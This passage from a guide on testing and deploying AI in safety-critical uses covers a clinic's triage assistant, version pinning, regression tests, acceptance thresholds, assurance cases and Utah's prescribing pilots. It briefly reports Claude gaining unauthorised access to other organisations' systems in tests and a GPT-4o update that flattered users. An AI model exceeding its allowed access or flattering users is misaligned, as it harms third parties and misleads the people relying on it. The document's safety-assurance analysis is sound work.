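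A model's documentation may not be updated after fine-tuning. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds that a company that does become one should mainly have to document what it changed. Usually, the only model card describes the model before fine-tuning. The company still has to document its high-risk system, but nobody upstream will have tested the altered model.

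**Instructions** can change a model's results without changing its weights. In the triage test described earlier, models appeared to underrate more emergencies when they answered in free text than when they chose a letter. A company that instructs the model to write friendly, flowing prose therefore has no reason to expect the results a developer got with multiple-choice answers.

**Retrieval**, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model, often makes answers more accurate but can also weaken safeguards. In *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze put harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieved documents. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions without documents and 9.2 percent with them. Models sometimes gave unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless. Llama 3 8B is small and now old, so the effect may differ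 in size for the company's model. The company should still repeat its tests for forbidden drug advice with the medical references switched on.

**Tools** let a model act on a wrong belief. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's released products have, so the incidents don't show how often a released model would do this. They do show that the same behaviour can be harmless or harmful depending on what the model is connected to. For example, the patient assistant might correctly cancel an appointment in a test calendar, and cancel a real patient's appointment in the same way because somebody had connected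 it to the real calendar by mistake.

An update can make test results out of date overnight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more likely to flatter and agree with users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but none of them specifically tracked this tendency, and OpenAI went ahead with the release even though some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off. A triage service that switched to the new version that weekend would have had a model more likely to agree with a patient who said "it's only heartburn", and OpenAI's test results would not have shown the change.

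The developer's bad news therefore carries over better than its good news. A report that the model invents drug interactions is still a reason to test for them, but a report that it almost never does so is only a reason to shortlist the model. Evidence that a model lacks an ability falls in between. If skilled testers could not get a model to plan an attack on a computer network, instructions about triage are unlikely to change that, but fine-tuning or a new tool might.

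### Fixing the version and testing each change

A company can avoid some unexpected changes in the model by version pinning, which means requesting one dated version instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. The patient assistant's specification already requires this. Pinning gives the company time to test a replacement before patients use it.

A pinned version keeps its known faults and may miss security improvements. Suppliers also retire old versions. If a full retest with doctors and nurses takes eight weeks and the contract requires only four weeks' notice, the clinic will have to choose between an untested assistant and none. The company should negotiate a notice period that leaves enough time for its tests.

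A pinned model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in the way Anthropic ran its models degraded some of Claude's answers. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. To notice such problems, the company can run a fixed set of conversations every day. If a fault makes the assistant fail 3 percent of cases it used to handle reliably, 100 independent cases will reveal at least one failure with probability

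1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 percent

When the company wants to change something itself, it needs a regression test, which checks whether the change has broken anything that worked before. It runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks at each case where they differ. Suppose the test contains 1,000 cases, 100 of them emergencies. The old version gets 960 right and the new one 970, so the update looks like an improvement:

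| | All cases | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Old version wrong | 40 | 2 |
| Corrected by the new version | 35 | 1 |
| Newly wrong | 25 | 6 |
| New version wrong | 30 | 7 |

The new version misses seven emergencies where the old one missed two. It misses six that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed. This could be bad luck, because if each change were equally likely to help or harm, seven changes would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about one time in eight. A researcher might say that the test has not shown a difference, but the company should be stricter about switching, because the old version has done better so far and nothing obliges the company to replace it before testing more emergencies.

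Regression cases become less informative as the company rewrites its instructions to pass them, so the company should hold back some cases that it never uses to make fixes, and add new ones from recent calls. It should also run each case several times on both versions, so it doesn't mistake the model's ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

Not every change needs every test. A sensible starting plan might be:

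| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | All of them, including the planted-error test with nurses |
| Edited instruction | All emergencies, plus a sample of complaints the edit should not affect |
| New medical reference | Cases on its subject, plus attempts to get forbidden advice |
| New tool, such as a booking calendar | Every unsafe action on the hazard list, checked against the tool's own records |
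| Different filter | Emergencies and ordinary cases with alarming words |

Because instructions interact, the second row includes complaints that the edit should not affect. A new instruction to be brief in skin cases could lead the assistant to drop a question about chest pain.

### When a change needs a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under EU guidance on product rules, the maker does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves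 unchanged.

Schnurr gives the example of a supplier that replaces the general-purpose model inside a system that screens job applicants, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment. The provider can therefore describe the system narrowly and face a new assessment after many updates, or plan for more changes at the start and do more work then. Schnurr wants official guidance with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, like those regulators already give for medical devices.

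The United States has a more developed procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

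For the patient assistant, such a plan could cover the yearly addition of new medical references. It would name the sources, the cases to rerun, the largest acceptable loss on each measure, and the steps for restoring the old references if something goes wrong. Replacing the model is harder to plan for. The FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the company can verify and validate, and the company can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The company could commit to a test that any replacement must pass, but the regulator might reasonably object that an unknown model may fail in ways the test was not designed to find.

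Both procedures also assess one product at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors the patient on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner if the estimated risk was high. The maker of the first system releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose an 80-year-old's estimate falls from 24 to 17 percent, and the ward system counts only patients above 20 percent as high-risk. The ward system will then wait longer to warn the nurses about her, although its own maker has changed nothing and tested it only with the old estimates. Neither maker's change plan would necessarily reveal this, so the hospital has to keep a list of which systems use outputs from others and test them together when one changes.

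## Setting acceptance criteria and deciding whether to deploy

The company and the clinic now have test results, a measured catch rate for the nurses and whatever the supplier was willing to tell them. They still have to decide what result would be good enough. An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition, fixed before testing, that a system must meet before anyone deploys it. One example is "The assistant misses at most 21 of 300 emergencies taken from past calls". "The assistant is good at recognising emergencies" is too vague, because two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether it had passed.

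The condition has to be set before the test because a test produces many numbers to choose from. If the assistant is exactly as good as the current service on ten unrelated measures, it has a 40 percent chance of looking significantly better on at least one, at the usual 5 percent level. A company that picks its measure after the test can truthfully report that one. EU law leaves the provider to set the figures, so the clinic should ask to see the criteria before the test. Its doctors and some of its patients should help set them, since the company doesn't bear the medical risk.

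### Four kinds of threshold

An absolute limit caps the harm a model may cause, however well or badly the alternative performs. A clinic might require that the assistant miss at most one emergency in 20. The best argument for such a limit is that everyone exposed to a risk is entitled to a minimum level of safety, which benefits to other people can't override. An absolute limit also protects people where existing practice is terrible, and an outsider can check whether a model meets it without measuring the alternative.

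A clinic can instead require that the system be no worse than the comparator, which is whatever people would use without it. Rejecting the system leaves the comparator's risks in place. If a clinic rejects an assistant for missing 6 percent of emergencies and keeps a service that misses 10 percent, more emergencies will be missed. But the comparator may be bad, or nobody may know how good it is. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that "no worse than baseline" arguments often rest on human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified.

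British safety law has long required employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Unlike the other thresholds, this rule covers a system that meets a set limit but still carries a danger that two weeks of programming would remove. But it gives no clear point at which to stop adding safeguards, because somebody can always propose another, and people disagree about what is grossly disproportionate.

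The remaining approach is to choose the option with the greatest expected benefit, which the clinic calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This counts everybody, including people still waiting in the telephone queue. But it requires the clinic to put numbers on very different harms, and it would allow worse advice for Spanish speakers if English speakers gained enough.

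A model can make fewer errors than people but cause larger losses. Suppose a bank reads 100,000 invoices a year, and its clerks misread 300 amounts at an average loss of €40, or €12,000 in total. A model misreads only 100, but it sometimes drops a decimal point, so its average loss is €500 and its total loss is €50,000. It also saves €30,000 in wages. For €5,000 a year, the bank could add a program that compares each invoice's total with the sum of its lines and catches 80 percent of the model's errors.

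| Threshold | Verdict on the model without the extra check |
|---|---|
| At most 50 misread amounts a year | Reject: it misreads 100, though the clerks misread 300 |
| No more misread amounts than the clerks | Accept |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Not yet: €5,000 would prevent losses of €40,000 |
| Greatest expected benefit | Reject: a net cost of €20,000 against the clerks' €12,000 |

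With the check, the model misreads 20 amounts at a loss of €10,000 and passes on all four. A safeguard won't always resolve a disagreement, but it is worth looking for a cheap one before arguing about which threshold is right.

An organisation can also combine these approaches. The clinic could set absolute limits for a few failures that no patient should face, such as a message about suicide that never reaches a crisis worker. For other failures, it could require the assistant to do at least as well as the current service. It could then check whether the cost of each proposed safeguard is out of proportion to the risk it reduces, and choose among the remaining options by expected benefit. The absolute limits need the most thought. If the clinic's own nurses fail to meet a limit, applying it only to the assistant could rule out an improvement, while applying it to both would give the clinic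 a reason to close its telephone line as well.

### Choosing the comparator

The patient assistant would replace or supplement a telephone service, so the clinic needs to know how often that service misses emergencies. Suppose the clinic follows up 200 emergencies from last year. In 16 of them, the caller hung up before a nurse answered. Nurses misjudged four of the other 184. The service therefore missed 20 emergencies, or 10 percent.

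Nurses who answer the call miss about 2 percent. An assistant that misses 6 percent is about three times as bad as a nurse but better than the whole service, whose 10 percent miss rate includes the effect of the queue. A company selling the assistant will prefer the 10 percent figure, and a nurses' union the 2 percent one. Both figures are correct, and the right one depends on what the assistant would replace. The clinic should compare the assistant with the whole service if it would take over all the calls, and with the nurses if it would take calls that a nurse would have answered within a minute.

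Utah's government considered letting AI renew prescriptions without the patient's full electronic record. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the AI's information with what US prescribers ordinarily have for a renewal, which is often incomplete. That is fairer than comparing the AI with an ideal doctor who has read the full record. The memo also counts the harm done when patients go without their medicine. It notes that the risks differ between emergency, urgent and chronic care, so its conclusion about refills doesn't transfer to triage.

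### Six missed emergencies in 100

The clinic tests the assistant on 100 emergencies, and the assistant misses six. Its estimated miss rate of 6 percent is lower than the service's 10 percent, but the one-sided 95 percent upper bound, calculated with the method described earlier for clean tests, is about 11.5 percent. An assistant with a true miss rate of 10 percent would miss six or fewer in about 12 percent of such tests. The clinic therefore has not shown whether the assistant is worse than the service.

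The wording of the criterion could change the verdict. Medical researchers who want to show that a treatment is "non-inferior" usually allow a margin by which it may be worse and still pass. With a margin of two percentage points, the assistant would have to stay below 12 percent, and the same six misses would be a pass. A margin can be reasonable if the assistant has other advantages, such as answering at 3 am, but one set after the results are in has probably been chosen to fit them.

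The 10 percent figure is also uncertain. The service missed 20 of 200 emergencies, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 15 percent, and treating it as exactly 10 makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

Someone who cares only about expected benefit would instead read the result as favouring deployment, judging by missed emergencies alone. If the clinic starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, six misses in 100 imply an 89 percent probability that the assistant's miss rate is below 10 percent, and its expected miss rate is about 7 percent. That starting assumption is debatable, and the calculation leaves out needless trips to hospital.

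### Comparing the options

A larger test could settle the question. If the clinic tests the assistant on 300 new emergencies and requires at most 21 misses, an assistant with a true miss rate of 10 percent will pass less than 5 percent of the time. One with a rate of 6 percent will pass about 80 percent of the time. One with a rate of 8 percent will pass only about 30 percent of the time, even though it is also better than the service. A failure therefore wouldn't prove that the assistant is worse.

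**Narrower operating conditions** might exclude the complaints the assistant handles badly. Suppose four of the six misses were among 20 breathing emergencies. Without those 20, the assistant missed two of 80, and the upper bound falls to about 7.7 percent. The clinic needs new cases to confirm this apparent pass, because it chose the exclusion after seeing where the misses were, and most sets of results would contain a similar cluster. It needs a new comparator too, because nurses may also do better on the emergencies that remain.

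A better way to narrow the use would be to keep the clinic's nurses and offer the assistant only to callers who have already waited ten minutes, because the service's main problem is people who hang up.

**Supervised use** means a nurse approves all advice before the patient sees it, except advice to call an ambulance. The figures in the table are based on three assumptions: the nurse catches only 30 percent of the misses, never makes correct advice worse, and works fast enough that nobody gives up waiting.

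**Refusal** means keeping the telephone service as it is.

| Option | Missed per 100 emergencies if the assistant misses 6% | If it misses 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, keep the present service | 10 | 10 |
| Assistant replaces the service | 6 | 11.5 |
| Nurse approves the assistant's advice | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Assistant only for callers who would hang up | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The last row adds the two emergencies that nurses misjudge to those the assistant would miss among the eight callers who now hang up. The total is lower than the present service's even at the upper bound, because those eight callers currently get no advice. The figures are optimistic in assuming that only these callers use the assistant. If half of the callers who would have waited for a nurse switch to the assistant because it is quicker, the service misses about 4 emergencies in 100, or 7 at the upper bound.

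A criterion about the assistant's error rate doesn't account for the emergencies the clinic misses while it waits. With 20,000 conversations a year and 20 emergencies in every 1,000, the clinic receives 400 emergencies a year and misses 40 of them. If the larger test takes three months and the clinic changes nothing meanwhile, it will miss another ten. On the figures above, offering the assistant to long-waiting callers would have prevented about seven of those misses.

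The clinic still has reasons to wait. If it deploys early, it may cut nurses' hours and then find the cuts hard to reverse, and one well-publicised death could turn patients against a better version later. These are reasons not to replace the telephone service, but they are much weaker reasons not to help callers who would otherwise give up. Given these numbers, the clinic should start with the limited use, run the 300-case test at the same time, and extend the service only if the assistant passes.

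### The assurance case

A regulator, or a new medical director, will want to see why the clinic thinks the assistant is safe enough. An assurance case sets out the reasons, for a stated use, as a structured argument supported by evidence. Engineers call it a "safety case" when the argument is about safety alone. Lee and colleagues describe three components. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the assistant misses at most 11.5 percent of emergencies". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that the test cases resemble the patients.

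Most problems in an assurance case are in the argument, which a folder of test reports usually lacks. The case should therefore also list the doubts that would defeat each claim, which engineers call defeaters, and record what the clinic has done about them.

For the limited use, the main claim could be that when this version of the assistant advises registered adults who have waited ten minutes, the clinic misses fewer emergencies than it does now. This comparative argument needs five supporting claims.

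| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The present service misses about 10% of emergencies, mostly because callers hang up | Follow-up of 200 emergencies | Many who hung up went straight to hospital, so they lost nothing |
| The assistant misses at most 11.5% | 100 test emergencies | The cases came from answered calls, and people who hang up may be sicker or write less |
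| Most callers who would have waited still speak to a nurse | Counts from a two-week trial | The assistant is quicker, so nearly everyone chooses it |
| People outside the service's limits reach a nurse | Test messages about children and pregnancy | A father's message never mentions that the patient is a baby |
| Patients get the version that the clinic tested | A dated version and a fixed daily set of conversations | The supplier changes how it runs the model |

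Writing the doubts down makes it possible to ask how bad each would have to be. Take the third row. If a share s of the 92 callers per 100 who would have waited switch to the assistant, the number of missed emergencies at the upper bound is

2(1 − s) + 0.115(8 + 92s) = 2.9 + 8.6s

This stays below 10 until s passes about 0.82. The case therefore holds if half the callers switch but fails if nine in ten do, so the clinic knows to monitor s. The first row is a greater threat to the case, because if most of the people who hung up got help elsewhere, the present service is hardly worse than its nurses, and much of the benefit disappears.

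Traditional assurance cases assume that a system stays as its engineers specified it, but a supplier's model may change. Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates that link claims to live measurements, so that a new result can reopen the case. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This example shows that people can fill in the templates, but not that the templates help them make better decisions.

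Assurance cases have failed badly in older industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe. A company that writes the case for its own assistant could make the same mistake. The clinic should give the table to someone who gains nothing from a launch and ask them to add entries to the last column.

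### Stages, stop rules and monitoring

Some doubts can be resolved only by using the model with real patients. In a staged deployment, the organisation starts with a few patients and checks the results closely, then expands use when the results meet a condition it set in advance. A stop rule specifies which results would make the organisation return to an earlier stage. Without one, people tend to explain away bad results because they have already committed staff, money and their reputations to the launch.

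The clinic can calculate beforehand how often a stop rule would be triggered. Suppose it pauses the assistant if it misses eight or more of the first 50 emergencies. An assistant that misses 6 percent of emergencies would trigger the rule about 1 percent of the time, and one that misses 20 percent would trigger it about 81 percent of the time. One that misses 10 percent, no better than the old service, would trigger it only 12 percent of the time. The rule can therefore catch a very high miss rate but is nearly useless for detecting a small shortfall, which is the purpose of the 300-case test.

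At full use, the clinic would see 50 emergencies in six or seven weeks. In the limited stage, with only the callers who would have hung up, it would see about 32 in a year, too few for any rule based on rates. It expects only about two misses a year at that stage, so it can pause after each one until a doctor has worked out what happened.

The clinic first has to find the misses, which are among the people the assistant told to wait. At full use with a 6 percent miss rate, roughly one in 800 of those people would have an emergency. If the clinic phoned 200 of them at random each month, it would find about one miss every four months. Checking hospital admissions for all its patients would find far more, if local hospitals agree to share the data. Even without outcome data, the clinic can watch for sudden changes, such as a fall in the share of patients sent to hospital or a rise in the share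 handed to nurses.

A stop rule works only if someone on duty has the authority to switch the assistant off and the clinic has a fallback. If it has dismissed the nurses who used to answer the telephone, it cannot follow the rule in practice.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is running staged deployments of medical AI. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test a new technology. In one pilot, Nolla Health's AI issues adults prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.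 The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

If the reviewing physicians notice every serious error, the chance that they see at least one is as follows.

| True rate of serious errors | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Finding no errors in 100 prescriptions supports an error rate below about 3 percent, and finding none in 500 supports a rate below about 0.6 percent. If physicians catch only 70 percent of the errors, the second limit rises to nearly 0.9 percent. The stages can therefore reveal a system that is often wrong, but they would probably miss an error that harms one patient in 1,000. A physician who reviews a prescription the same day may also miss harm that appears later, such as a reaction after weeks of use.

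The numbers are defensible for this product because the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and most mistakes with a skin cream cause irritation rather than death. The same numbers would be far too small for triage. About two emergencies would occur among 100 patients and about ten among 500, and an assistant that misses one emergency in ten would still have a 35 percent chance of getting all ten right. A clinic that borrows Utah's plan should set its sample size by the number of emergencies rather than the number of patients.

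Patient numbers alone also aren't acceptance criteria. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians might disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, and someone has to decide whether four is acceptable and whether the subject of the disagreement matters. ASCO AI in Oncology's account gives the size of each stage but no error rate that would return the pilot to an earlier one. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to follow a safety protocol in an attached schedule, where such a rule would naturally belong. The agreement also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and specifies that the state is not endorsing the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told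 ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves federal questions open, including whether the product is a medical device that needs FDA review.

In an older pilot that has produced some results, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in the second phase. The difference is large, because 1,000 reviews that find no errors support an error rate below 0.3 percent, while 100 support only a rate below 3 percent.

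Doctronic has publicly cited 97 percent agreement between its AI and doctors. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the first physician to review each case agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and the 97 percent figure counts every case that either of them approved. Cases the first physician approved apparently didn't get a second review, so the second review could only raise the figure. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69 percent of the time and otherwise thought it was too cautious.

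The volume is also small. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, an average of about three per medicine. About three months after launch, a status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. At that point the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its suspension in April. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. Both positions are understandable, because no serious incident had been reported but the pilot had handled too few requests for that to be reassuring.

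The state has since proposed permanent rules for the 2027 legislative session, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft of 24 November. The draft distinguishes systems that act only after a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review". Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. A physician's review of prescriptions the day after they are issued doesn't meet that definition, so under the draft a pilot like Nolla's would leave the most closely supervised class after its hundredth patient.

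The strongest safeguard in the acne pilot may be the limit on what the AI can prescribe, which doesn't depend on the stages. Nolla says its AI can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance. If that limit works, the AI can't prescribe morphine at any point, however many prescriptions physicians review. It can still choose the wrong cream or treat something that isn't acne.

### Whether a model may control something safety-critical

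Engineers disagree about how much limits of this kind can achieve. The engineer Missy Cummings wrote in 2025 that generative AI "is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems" (quoted in Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2025, *Assured Autonomy*). She would prohibit its use to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. The case for this prohibition is strong, because nobody can currently predict which inputs will lead a language model to invent something, and testing can't demonstrate a failure rate close to zero.

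Dai and colleagues agree with much of this, writing that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint and that a generator is hard to certify when somebody corrects its outputs afterwards. They disagree with Cummings about the remedy. In their framework, a model can take on more autonomy if engineers add explicit constraints, tests against worst-case conditions, monitoring and a fallback.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter design for cars, drones and robots. The general-purpose model helps interpret the scene and suggest plans but doesn't directly control the machine. A learned controller normally operates the machine, while a separate program, the runtime monitor, checks that controller's behaviour against stated limits. If the learned controller is about to break a limit, a simpler controller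 that engineers have verified takes over.

If a system is allowed to fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours, and its learned part does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, then the monitor and the safe controller together may fail in at most one in a million of those dangerous situations. That is still demanding, but engineers can analyse a small program that enforces a speed limit in ways that they can't analyse a language model.

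Zheng and colleagues are right about a system only if its safety doesn't depend on the model being correct. For that, engineers must be able to state what is dangerous, a monitor separate from the model must detect it in time, and a safe action must be available. Hallucinations then needn't be predictable, because the monitor will stop their effects. If any of these conditions fails, a verified controller only makes the system look safer, and Cummings is right about that system.

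Suppose a warehouse robot has a laser scanner that cuts the motor whenever anything comes within a metre. This safeguard meets all the conditions, since distance is measurable, the scanner doesn't use the model, and stopping is usually safe. Suppose instead that the safe controller relies on the model's description of the aisle. If that description omits a worker, the verified controller will drive into the worker even though it is working correctly and keeping to its speed limit. Zheng and colleagues use general-purpose models to build the description of the scene, and they acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into it. Their paper and the one by Dai and colleagues propose research programmes, so neither shows that a complete system of this kind reaches the required failure rate.

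For weapons, the conditions only partly hold. A verified program can keep a drone inside a permitted area, because position is measurable. No comparable program can confirm that the person on the screen is a combatant. Cummings's position is hardest to answer here, because a monitor would have to solve the same problem the designers wanted the model to solve.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, applied the robot engineers' approach to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. One model proposes a reply, and an observer model checks it against outside rules and the course of the conversation, then blocks or redirects it if necessary. They say this gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the observer can't reliably determine the person's state and nobody can fully specify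 social norms.

The patient assistant falls between the robot and the therapist in how far its safety can be checked without the model. Its fixed emergency questions work without the model, and "call an ambulance" is a reasonably safe response to a listed sign. For a symptom that isn't on the list, no separate program can verify that "rest at home" is right, so only a nurse can check the advice independently.
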